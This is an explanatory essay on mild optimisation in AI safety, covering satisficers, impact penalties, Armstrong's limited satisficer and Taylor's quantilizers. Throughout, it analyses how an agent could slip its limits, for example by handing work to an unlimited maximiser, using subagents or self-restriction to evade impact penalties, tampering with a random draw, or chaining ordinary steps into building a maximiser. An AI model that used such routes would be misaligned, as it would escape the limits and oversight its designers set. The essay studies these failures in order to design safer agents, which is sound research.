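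The risk per generation could be far below 5 per cent if the satisficer is a trained neural network. Copying a network means copying a long list of numbers, so the copy keeps whatever limits the original had. Turning the network into an equally capable maximiser is much harder if its restraint is spread across those numbers rather than contained in a single line of code. The agent would probably have to train a new network. It would then face much the same problem as human designers, who have to get a new agent to want the right thing. People would also notice a training run more easily than a small edit.

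This is a good reply to the claim that the change is always easy. It is weaker against delegation, since a satisficer can hand its task to an existing maximiser without training one. A copy also inherits both the original's limits and its willingness to accept a maximiser, so easy copying may only postpone the change until a maximiser becomes easy to find.

The satisficer itself has a reason to be cautious about creating a new agent, because that agent might not obey it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when a principal should let another agent make a decision for her. They prove that she should be willing to delegate *every* decision problem only if the agent shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and values, which amounts to near-perfect alignment.

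Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a woman thinks rain is as likely as not. She will be offered a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and costs her *x* if it doesn't, but she doesn't yet know *x*. Her adviser will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks these figures are far too cautious, because she is sure that it always rains when the adviser says 60 and never when the adviser says 40. If *x* is 0.5, she expects the adviser to accept the bet only when it will rain, which gains her 0.25 on average, whereas she would expect to gain nothing by choosing alone. If *x* is 0.9, the adviser always declines. She would want to accept if she knew the adviser's figure was 60, but without the adviser she would decline too. Whatever *x* is, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing alone, even though she and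 her adviser disagree.

Herrmann and colleagues add that delegating to an agent with different values can be worthwhile if the agent has wider reach, meaning that more acts are available to it. For example, people hire financial advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees. Wider reach can also count against delegation, since a more capable agent may get into situations the principal would never have met, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

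The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, and it concerns a principal who wants to do at least as well in each separate problem. A threshold satisficer needs only an average that reaches its target over the problems it expects, so it can tolerate much more disagreement with a successor, even though the successor makes every later decision. Moreover, a maximiser with the same U and the same beliefs is not misaligned with the satisficer. The theorem therefore gives the satisficer a reason to hesitate before training a new agent that might end up with a different utility function, but not before removing its own stopping rule.

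### Errors that grow down the line

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification can be harmless, but their proof assumes a perfect maximiser. Tětek and colleagues showed that the loss from small errors in choosing can grow exponentially, while the loss from the other kinds of error they studied does not grow over time.

If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the agent's first choice falls short of the best by at most ε, the largest expected loss from step *n* onwards, measured at that step, is

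min(ε / γⁿ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent could have gained, so by then the agent may lose everything. The loss from errors about the utility function, the world or the discount rate has a limit that does not depend on *n*. The next table gives the limits on the loss when γ is 0.9 and each error is 0.01.

| Step | Error in choosing | Error in the utility function | Error in beliefs |
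|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still makes the best choice according to those beliefs, so it won't adopt a successor it considers worse, though a careless agent might. Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that every such agent will do so badly.

A threshold satisficer can be careless in this sense by design, so its line of successors can end in an idle agent as well as in a maximiser. If the best possible total is 10 and the target is 9.9, the satisficer's first choice may fall short of the best by ε = 0.1, and the formula applies with that value. This agent could accept a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing forever, since that successor is worth about 9.903. With a target of 5, seven steps of work would be enough.

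### When the risk is large enough to matter

Suppose a job is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the satisficer's target is 0.95. Working alone, it has a 97 per cent chance of success. It could save a lot of work by building a subagent, which would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time if it obeyed and never if it didn't. If *q* is the probability that the subagent obeys, the satisficer accepts delegation when

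0.999 × q ≥ 0.95

This requires *q* to be at least about 95.1 per cent. A maximiser would delegate only if *q* were above about 97.1 per cent, because below that it would do better alone. Between the two figures, the satisficer may delegate even though it expects a worse result, and it will do so if it breaks ties by choosing the least effort. The risk of disobedience stops such a satisficer from delegating only when it pushes the expected result below the target.

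Raising the target makes the satisficer more selective about subagents, but may also force it to use one. With a target of 0.98, the satisficer can no longer do the job alone, so it has to find a subagent that obeys at least 98.1 per cent of the time.

The calculation also ignores how much harm a disobedient subagent does. A subagent that leaves a car unpainted scores 0, whether or not it also floods the town.

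A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has some reason to care about these risks, but only because it could lose too much of its margin. How well it protects that margin over a long job depends on its foresight. Suppose a job has 20 stages, all of which must go right. The satisficer can do any stage perfectly, but delegating a stage to a subagent would save it work, at a 5 per cent risk of ruining the job. If it assumes at each stage that the rest will go perfectly, delegating always seems to leave a 95 per cent chance of success, which is enough. It therefore delegates all 20 stages, and the job's chance of success falls to about 36 per cent.

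A satisficer that foresees its own later choices does better. It knows that it will delegate the last stage, so delegating the nineteenth as well would cut the chance of success to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. It therefore does the nineteenth stage itself and, by the same reasoning, all the earlier ones, so the job succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

This kind of foresight helps a satisficer reject successors that would miss its target, but a loyal maximiser would meet the target. A satisficer that wants nine paperclips has a reason to reject a subagent that will probably make staples, or nothing, but not one that will reliably make a trillion paperclips. The better it can predict what that subagent will do, the surer it can be that the result will be enough.

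## Can the goal forbid handing the job to a maximiser?

A satisficer has no reason of its own to reject a loyal maximiser, so its designer has to supply one. The obvious candidate is a ban on becoming or building maximisers, which Armstrong mentioned in 2011. Such a ban is easy to write for the agent's own actions, but much harder to extend to whatever the agent builds, hires or persuades.

### Limits on the agent's own resources

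Suppose an agent may use at most 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity on a job, roughly what a desktop computer uses in a day. That isn't enough to run a factory, but the agent can email somebody who has one, and the factory's electricity won't count towards the limit. A limit on computation has the same gap. A program that copies itself can be very short, so the agent can write one well within its allowance and leave the copies to compute elsewhere.

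The limit does work where the agent and its subagents share one allowance. Many operating systems let an administrator give a group of programs a fixed share of memory and processor time, and any program that a member starts joins the group automatically. An agent in such a group gets no extra computation by building a subagent, unless the agent can reach another computer. As with BoMAI's sealed room, the restraint comes from the agent's surroundings, not its goal.

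The reading-group participant who suggested an energy limit wanted it to include all activity under the agent's control. This would cover a subagent that takes orders from the agent, but not one that the agent releases to act without orders, which is probably more dangerous. Including everything the agent *causes* would be too strict. Buying a tin of paint causes some activity at a factory, a warehouse and a bank, so the limit would rule out buying paint.

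### What counts as a subagent?

A ban on subagents would avoid this accounting, but a program would have to apply the definition of a subagent to every plan it considers. The definition used so far, an agent that the first one builds, copies or hires to do part of its task, is clear enough for discussing examples, but many plans are borderline cases.

Suppose the agent orders paperclips from a company that already makes them. The agent didn't build the company, but if the order is large enough, the company will build new factories. An employee who stays late because the agent asked her to is certainly an agent, but she may have been working on the same job anyway. Or the agent might leave fragments of code on a thousand computers that together search for steel, though no single fragment chooses anything.

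Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives an even simpler case, in which a rolling boulder does the same job as a robot. Momentum determines the boulder's path just as a program determines the robot's, so it is hard to say why only the robot should count as a subagent.

Optimisation also comes in degrees. Arbital's article on mild optimisation, which the Alignment Forum reprints as *soft optimizer*, points out that anyone who installs a thermostat is forcing part of the world to have a particular temperature. To avoid forbidding a lot of harmless equipment, a ban would have to exempt thermostats and draw a line somewhere between them and maximisers. Machines of every strength fall in between, such as a program that buys electricity when it is cheap or one that runs a power station.

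An imprecise definition matters more for a maximiser than for a threshold satisficer. A maximiser that gains from delegating will look for the most powerful helper the definition allows. A threshold satisficer stops at the first acceptable plan, so on an easy job even a rough definition may keep it away from dangerous helpers. The definition is more likely to fail on a hard job, where the agent has to try many plans before it finds one that is good enough.

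### Making subagents equally mild

A designer could allow subagents but require them to be as mild as the agent that builds them. Arbital's proposal would rule out successors that optimise harder, and would also count any optimising process the agent sets off, even as a side effect, towards the agent's total optimisation.

Forbidding an agent from handing the job to a maximiser requires a way to measure optimisation. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong briefly suggests that an AI could construct such a measure and then keep its own score low, but he doesn't say what the measure would be. A simple candidate is the number of options from which an agent picks the best. Suppose the limit is 1,000, and the agent divides a project among ten subagents that all obey it. Each picks the best of 1,000 plans for its own part, so together they pick one combination out of 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. The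 limit therefore has to apply to all the subagents together, along with anything they build. If the ten subagents shared it equally, each could choose between only about two options, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Research on corrigible agents, which don't resist when people correct them or shut them down, addresses a related problem. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition therefore covers every later generation of agents. But Hudson assumes that the set of actions that create agents without this property is already specified. To identify those actions in practice, a designer would have to decide what counts as creating an agent and predict how the new agent would behave.

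An agent is more likely to pass a limit on to its successors if the limit is part of its utility function. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman simulated an agent that makes petrol and electric cars in a toy universe. The agent tended to avoid creating successors with materially different reward functions, though it was indifferent to some changes that wouldn't affect its decisions. Similarly, a maximiser whose utility function includes a penalty for harm would have a reason to build subagents with the same penalty, but nothing similar protects a satisficer's stopping rule. How useful the inherited penalty is depends on what it measures.

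### Charging for changes to the world

An impact penalty is a charge for changing the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's utility function as

U = u − μR

Here *u* measures how well the agent does the task, *R* measures its impact, and *μ* is the penalty per unit of impact. *u* has a ceiling so that the agent can't justify a huge impact by doing extremely well at the task. Suppose *u* is 1 if the car is painted and 0 if the agent does nothing, and *μ* is 0.01. The agent will then never accept an expected impact of more than 100 units, because it would do better by doing nothing.

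If *R* included every effect of building a maximiser, the penalty would rule out building one, and the designer wouldn't need to define a subagent. But impact is difficult to measure. According to *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), the agent needs a default world to compare with the actual one, a measure of the difference between them, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

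Each obvious choice of default world causes trouble:

- If the default is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything.
- If the default is a world in which the agent never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.
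- If the default is a world in which the agent stops acting now, a self-driving car approaching a bend compares its plans with a crash.

Researchers have also proposed several measures of the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions" compares a very long list of facts about the two worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises the agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Breaking a vase, for example, would be penalised because it makes every state with the vase intact unreachable.

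Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which charges the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said he had wanted an agent to preserve its ability to do a range of things without having to know its designers' true goal. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for an action *a* is

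Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ(a) is the best score the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the best it could expect after doing nothing for one step. Suppose buying a factory would let the agent make 1,000 staples instead of 10, and 1,500 nails instead of 20. The penalty is 990 + 1,480 = 2,470, even if the agent never makes a staple or a nail.

The size of an impact is a poor guide to how bad it is. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of two chemical reactions, one producing toxic waste and the other harmless waste. A measure of only the amount of waste wouldn't distinguish between them. A designer using attainable utility can account for some of this difference through the choice of other goals, but then has to know which effects matter.

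The weight on the impact penalty, *μ*, is also hard to set. The agent does nothing if the weight is too high, and the penalty hardly restrains it if the weight is too low. Naiff and Goel describe starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the agent does the job. This is safe only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. They also warn that the agent has a reason to alter its world model so that the model predicts a low impact, since the agent could then pursue the task without being penalised.

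### What the penalties miss

Armstrong's 2020 post found that a subagent can undermine some of these three measures. Attainable utility and relative reachability depend on what one particular agent can do. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical. If the agent buys a factory, its ability to make staples rises and it incurs the penalty. If an independent subagent buys the factory and ignores the first agent's requests for staples, the first agent's ability may hardly change, so the penalty can stay low while the subagent becomes very powerful.

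Giving the subagent an exact copy of the utility function doesn't solve this. The copy would penalise changes in the *first* agent's abilities, so the subagent could still gain power without being penalised for it.

| Measure | What it charges for | What happens if the agent builds an independent subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a list of facts about the world | The subagent's changes still count |
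| Relative reachability | Making states of the world harder for the agent to reach | The charge for losing options still works, but the subagent can gain power |
| Attainable utility | Changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals | The limit on gaining power largely fails |

The table assumes the default is a world in which the agent never acted. Some designs instead compare each action with doing nothing for a single step. Once the agent stops acting, there is no difference to measure, so its later penalties are zero whatever the subagent does.

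Armstrong found that subagents help an agent evade a penalty for becoming too powerful, but not a penalty for becoming too weak. This fits with *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), in which Holtman expects penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility to favour subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. An agent penalised for losing abilities should keep its subagents under control, whereas one penalised for gaining abilities has a reason to give up that control, because the measure includes anything a controlled subagent could do on its orders.

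Armstrong uses examples of robots moving between buttons on small grids, with some mathematics to suggest that the result is general. He doesn't prove that an agent could always build a suitable subagent, and the subagent may have to obey some restrictions. A rule against becoming *able* to do something can turn into a weaker rule against doing it. But an agent would benefit even from a subagent that only reduced the penalty, and Armstrong expects a powerful agent to be good at finding one.

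He also notes that an agent can evade the penalty in the same way without a subagent. If a penalty depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions. For example, a robot that has made itself unable to turn can walk past a forbidden button without gaining the ability to press it. Even a perfect definition of a subagent would therefore not solve the whole problem.

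Turner responded by revising the penalty so that the agent is penalised for becoming better able to achieve its *own* goal. This removed several loopholes, but Armstrong pointed out that a subagent could still exploit the comparison with doing nothing. Turner agreed, though he didn't think this problem would defeat the approach. The revision also gives up some protection, because the agent isn't penalised for breaking a vase if vases have no bearing on its task.

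A reader of Armstrong's post thought the problem was deciding who is responsible. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, the blame depends on Carl's age and many other things, and the reader expected a robust measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner called responsibility a red herring and said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments. That evidence is relevant to ordinary side effects like broken vases, but it doesn't show what would happen with an agent that could build the subagents Armstrong describes.

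*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives low impact a separate score that takes priority over a bounded reward for the task. Scores for obedience, truthfulness and keeping the off switch available also come before the task. Nayebi claims to limit the probability of violating any of these, even for agents that create other agents and have learned the scores imperfectly. The strict ordering prevents an agent from trading safety for success at the task. But the low-impact score extends attainable utility preservation, so how well it guards against subagents depends on whether the extension counts what they can do.

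If the only aim is to stop an agent from building a maximiser, measuring the state of the world looks better than measuring the agent's abilities, because it counts a change no matter who caused it. This approach still requires a good list of facts to measure and a good forecast. An idle maximiser changes very little, so the agent incurs a penalty for building one only if it predicts what the maximiser will do later.

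### Armstrong's limited satisficer

Armstrong's list of requirements in *Defining a limited satisficer* avoids the word "subagent". He uses "satisficer" there in the informal sense, without a fixed threshold. Suppose the agent's goal is *u*, such as making paperclips, and *v* stands for some other goal, such as making staples. For many possible goals *v*, a maximiser of *v* should find that:

- it would gain little by changing the agent's goal from *u* to *v*;
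- it would gain little by trading with the agent;
- knowing whether the agent exists tells it little about the future;
- the agent's existence makes little difference to the expected value of *v*.

The agent should also not do much to help a maximiser of *u* or to resist a minimiser of *u*. It should avoid large impacts for small gains.

The requirement about helping a maximiser of *u* deals directly with delegation. Building a paperclip maximiser would greatly help any existing paperclip maximiser, so the limited satisficer shouldn't do it. Nor should it order from a company or scatter code if the result would be a vast number of paperclips. Because the requirement depends on who would benefit from a plan, it applies whether or not the plan creates an agent. However, it covers only maximisers of *u*, and the agent might build one with a different goal. The four requirements about *v* are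 meant to cover that case.

A limited satisficer resists a minimiser only weakly. If somebody keeps bending the paperclips straight, it should eventually let them, even if its owner would like the paperclips back. Armstrong accepts this drawback in return for an agent that doesn't escalate.

These requirements describe an agent but not how to build it. In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) proposed using a designer and a verifier to build one. The designer is an AI whose goal is to make *u* high and *v* low, but it has no information yet about *u* and *v* except that *u* has an upper limit that is easy to approach. It can affect the world only by designing the satisficer. The verifier's goal is to make *v* high, with a very small weight on *u*. It reads the designer's reasoning and can only approve or reject building the satisficer. If approved, the satisficer receives *u* as its goal.

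Suppose *u* is the number of paperclips, capped at 9, and *v* is the number of staples. The verifier values each staple at 1 and each paperclip at 0.01. The next table compares three designs with building nothing, by each of these measures.

| What the satisficer would do | Designer's score | Verifier's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 9 paperclips and leave staples alone | 9 | 0.09 | Both accept |
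| Make 9 paperclips and destroy 5 staples | 14 | −4.91 | The verifier refuses |
| Make 9 paperclips and 5 staples | 4 | 5.09 | The designer prefers the first design |

The designer would like to destroy staples, but it can't expect to destroy more than 0.09 of one. Because the designer doesn't know that *v* is about staples, its safest choice is a satisficer that leaves almost everything alone. It doesn't know *u* either, so the same design should work for many tasks.

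Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments. She thought that if none of the goals the designer considers for *v* is close to human values, the satisficer might destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any *v*. Armstrong replied that it could do this on a large scale only by destroying or neutralising people. The verifier expects, at least hypothetically, to act in the world later, and it would find almost any goal easier to achieve without human opposition, so removing people would have a large effect on *v*. Taylor said this made sense, and that she had assumed the verifier could only approve or refuse a design.

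She also suggested a second verifier that wants *v* to be low, so that a design would need the approval of both. Armstrong thought this was similar to a single verifier that wants resources but doesn't yet know whether it will end up wanting *v* to be high or low. Taylor pointed out that the two differ if the satisficer would add one staple and change nothing else. The verifier that dislikes staples would refuse, but one equally likely to end up liking or disliking them wouldn't care.

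Her last objection is the most serious for an agent that might build a maximiser. A satisficer can leave the *expected* value of *v* unchanged by choosing at random which maximiser to release. Suppose people would otherwise make a billion staples. The satisficer could release a staple maximiser that would make 10²⁰ staples with probability 10⁻¹¹, and otherwise a staple minimiser that would leave none. The expected number is still a billion, but a maximiser or a minimiser takes over the world in either case. Taylor described how to balance the probabilities for almost all goals at once. Armstrong didn't answer this in the thread. He had suggested giving extra weight to the goals that the satisficer harms most, but this wouldn't help if the average for every goal stays the same. A threshold satisficer can accept a hopeless gamble for the same reason, since both designs constrain only an average.

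### Paint one car pink

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a safe agent as one that people could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The agent should not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything in case it is a car, or paint cars white and shine a pink light on them. The table shows how the repairs fit together for a smaller task, painting a single car. It starts with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and each later row adds a clause to those above it.

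| Clause | Failure it removes | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Paint one car pink | Wanting more pink cars for their own sake | Endless work to make success more certain |
| A 95 per cent chance of success is enough | The need to keep raising that chance | The agent may still accept a plan that uses a maximiser |
| Only the car's colour at 5pm today counts | Projects that would pay off only after 5pm | Machines may keep running after 5pm |
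| Use at most 2 kilowatt-hours and one hour of computing | Large projects that the agent carries out itself | Somebody or something else can do the work |
| Keep the total change to the world below a set level | Large effects, whoever causes them, if the measure and forecast are right | Effects that the measure or forecast misses |
| Successors and subagents must obey all these limits | Openly handing the job to an unlimited maximiser | Helpers that the definition of a subagent misses |

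The impact clause sets a maximum and doesn't reward the agent for going below it, so the agent has no reason to push its side effects towards zero. Arbital recommends combining a small task, low impact and mild optimisation, since each covers a weakness in the others. According to Arbital, an agent with all three should be much more like one that paints the car and stops.

The inheritance clause can't simply repeat the other clauses for each subagent. Suppose the agent gives the washing, masking and spraying to three subagents, each of which has a 95 per cent chance of success and may use 2 kilowatt-hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, and the job may use 6 kilowatt-hours. To stay within the original terms, the subagents would have to share the 2 kilowatt-hours, and each would need about a 98.3 per cent chance of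 success.

The clause doesn't work for people either. The most sensible plan is probably to take the car to a paint shop, but the painter can't promise to use no more than her share of 2 kilowatt-hours or to have no further effect on the world after 5pm, so the designer would have to exempt her. An exemption for people would also let the agent persuade somebody to do what it may not do itself. Naiff and Goel give this as an alternative to building a subagent. A narrower exemption could cover ordinary purchases at ordinary prices, but the designer would then have to define those too.

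Sometimes no plan will meet every clause. The only pink paint might be in another country, or the car might belong to somebody who refuses permission. The instructions need to tell the agent to leave the car as it is in such cases and report that it couldn't do the job. Without that instruction, a programmer has to choose which limit to drop first, and an agent that drops the impact limit to meet the deadline could do what the impact limit was meant to prevent.

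## Does choosing at random among the better actions keep an agent mild?

The clause that forbids handing the job to a maximiser fails whenever its definition of a subagent misses something. Jessica Taylor, who raised the objections to Armstrong's verifier, also proposed an agent that needs no such definition. Her quantilizer starts from a source of actions people already trust and never takes any action much more often than that source would. She described it in the 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presented the design as a precise form of satisficing in its announcement *New paper* (2015).

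### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer has a utility function U, a base distribution D and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives a probability to every action, such as the chance that a human office worker with the same job would take it. The agent then:

1. ranks the actions by expected utility;
2. goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has passed have a total probability of *q* under D;
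3. picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

If an action falls across the cut-off, the agent counts only as much of its probability as it needs to reach *q*.

Suppose an office assistant program must get some paperclips and has five plans. The table gives its chance of choosing each plan for different values of *q*.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Base distribution (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.000001 |
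|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a paperclip maximiser | 10²⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Order a carton from a wholesaler | 5,000 | 4.9999% | 9.9998% | 49.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Order a box from a shop | 100 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Bend some wire | 10 | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget about it | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser would take the first plan, and a threshold satisficer with a target of 9 would accept any of the first four. A quantilizer with *q* = 1 imitates the office worker, including the worker's habit of forgetting. At *q* = 0.5 it mostly bends wire, and at one in a million it is a maximiser. It can still choose only plans that have some probability under D, but in this example those include the worst plan.

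Instead of listing every plan, a program can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. A smaller *q* requires more draws, about a million for every choice when *q* is one in a million. If this is too slow, a designer might search for high-scoring plans instead, but would then have to make sure that the search still followed the base distribution.

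### The bound on harm

Let *c(a)* be the harm that action *a* does, in any units, with no negative values. Nobody has to know what *c* is. When *q* is 0.1, the plans above the cut-off have a total probability of 0.1 under D, and the agent scales them up to a total of 1, which multiplies each by 10. In general, if Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

An action at the cut-off may get less than this, and an action below it gets zero. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all the actions gives

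Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/*q* times the expected harm of the base distribution. If *q* is 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of the office worker's plans, and if *q* is 0.01, at most a hundred times.

The bound covers harms that the designer never thought of. MIRI gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the actions of human traders almost never cause a crash, a quantilizer based on those traders will rarely cause one either. To guard against crashes, an impact penalty would need a list of facts that included them.

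Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on the same terms. Suppose a rule orders from one wholesaler more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If that wholesaler turned out to be a front for criminals and every other plan were harmless, the rule's expected harm would be more than 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. So any rule that keeps the bound for *every* possible harm must keep the probability of each action at or below D(a)/*q*. The quantilizer is the most useful of these rules because it gives the top plan as much probability as this limit allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

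### How small should q be?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result as a guarantee about the agent's overall performance. Suppose an action's true value is its score minus some hidden harm, and this harm averages at most *h* under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

E[U | quantilizer] − h/q

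Carey's post *When to use quantilization* explains why *h* might be small. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

For illustration, let the scores under the base distribution be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let *h* be 0.5.

| *q* | Average score | Most hidden harm, on average | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
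| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | about −400 |

Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the guarantee. Lowering it again to 0.01 adds 4.5 points to the average score but erases the earlier gain in the guarantee. The best value here is exactly 0.1, but a designer has to estimate the size of an unobservable harm to find it.

All of this assumes that *c* is never negative, meaning that an action can be worse than its score but not better. Some ordinary actions may be better than their scores. Suppose half of a trader's deals secretly do the world 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The trader does no harm on balance, but a quantilizer whose score happens to favour the harmful deals could do 1,000 units of harm every time. The bound still holds because it counts only the harm and ignores the good. Counted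 that way, the base distribution's expected harm is 500, so the bound allows up to 5,000 when *q* is 0.1. MIRI lists this as a weakness of the design, saying that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey proves that if hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden gains don't, either imitation or plain maximising gives the best guarantee. He thinks a fully general, autonomous task falls in the first category, because its effects may spread a long way in both directions. That leaves narrower tasks for quantilizers, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

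### Building a maximiser

In the paperclip example, building a maximiser has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, so a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 would choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. The plan ranks first, with 20 quadrillion times as many expected paperclips as the wholesaler's carton, but an even larger number would not change that probability. If the plan fell below the top tenth of the ranking, the agent would never choose it.

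Quantilizing improves on the threshold satisficer. MIRI's announcement says that maximising isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximiser is "bizarre" under the base distribution, the quantilizer will avoid it. Arbital similarly says that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer", or to build a more powerful optimiser.

Arbital's claim assumes that changes to the agent's own program are among the actions it draws from D. If an agent quantilizes its orders and emails but updates its code by some other routine, quantilizing does not protect it against a bad update. The draw also has to be safe from interference. Building a maximiser is the best plan on the list by the agent's own utility function, U, and only the random draw keeps the agent from choosing it. If some part of the program maximised U, that part would have a reason to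 tamper with the draw. Arbital says only that the design seems like it might be progress towards reflectively stable mildness.

Arbital describes a slightly different version, which starts from what would happen if the agent did nothing rather than from what a person would do. This agent acts as if an adversary could make some outcomes terrible, as long as doing nothing would still turn out tolerably on average. The adversary can do the most damage to outcomes that would hardly ever happen if the agent did nothing, so the agent spreads probability over many good outcomes instead of steering towards a single one.

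The same limit applies to good results. If one medical researcher in a billion would find a certain cure, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 finds it at most once in 100 million attempts. Arbital describes a long-run version of this problem, in which a quantilizer would fall short of good outcomes that are currently very improbable. The limit matters a great deal if a machine is meant to do what people can't, though it hardly affects a routine task such as getting paperclips for an office.

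### One choice after another

An office assistant makes many choices, and it has to build only one maximiser to do the damage. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance that it builds at least one is at most

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is about 1 per cent. Over 100,000 choices, the limit rises to about 63 per cent. Pure imitation of the office worker would give about 0.1 and 10 per cent.

Those figures treat building a maximiser as a single action, but it may take several steps, each of them ordinary. If the agent applies *q* separately at each of *k* steps, it can multiply the probability of each step by up to 1/*q*, and the probability of the whole sequence by up to (1/*q*)ᵏ.

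Suppose that building a maximiser takes ten steps, such as opening a text editor and renting a server, and that an office worker who has taken the earlier steps takes the next with a probability of one in four. The worker then completes all ten about once in a million jobs, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. A quantilizer that draws whole plans with a *q* of 0.1 does so at most about once in 100,000 jobs. But one that applies the same *q* at each step could take all ten with certainty, because a step with a base probability of one in four can fill the top tenth of the ranking by itself. The bound for the whole sequence is now ten billion times the worker's probability, which is more than one and so rules nothing out.

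Drawing whole plans at random, rather than each action separately, reduces the risk of harm but gives up some performance. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, with a uniform base distribution and a *q* of one eighth. If it quantilizes each number separately, both are always at least 0.875, and the sum averages about 1.88. If it quantilizes the pair, it can pick any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5, and the sum averages about 1.67. Suppose also that harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. Quantilizing each number separately then causes harm every time, which is 64 times as often as the base distribution does. Quantilizing the pair causes harm one time in eight, or 8 times as often as the base distribution.

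Quantilizing each choice separately would be acceptable if the total harm were the sum of the harms of the individual choices, because the factor for the total would then stay at 1/*q*. Taylor gave an example where that assumption fails badly. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The trading program could write a dangerous AI this way without giving any trade more than twice its base probability. Taylor added that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this, so the example is a stronger objection to assuming that harms add up than to quantilizing choices separately.

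A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, so *q* can likewise apply to each token or to the whole answer. Applying a *q* of 0.5 to the whole answer gives a factor of 2, but applying it to each token of a 1,000-token answer can raise the factor for the whole answer to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

### When delegation is ordinary

The figure of one in a million was an assumption about office workers. Programmers often hand work to optimising programs. If the job is to plan delivery routes, perhaps 5 per cent of the programmers in the base distribution would write or download a program that searches for the cheapest routes. If those programs find the best routes, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 will run such a program half the time.

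Most such programs are harmless, and the bound still applies to the ones that aren't. But the bound is relative to a machine that carries out a programmer's plan, not to the programmer. A programmer who starts an optimising program may notice that it is going wrong and stop it, but a machine that copies only the decision to start it will not. The base distribution is therefore trustworthy in the required sense only if its actions are safe without the people who usually supervise them.

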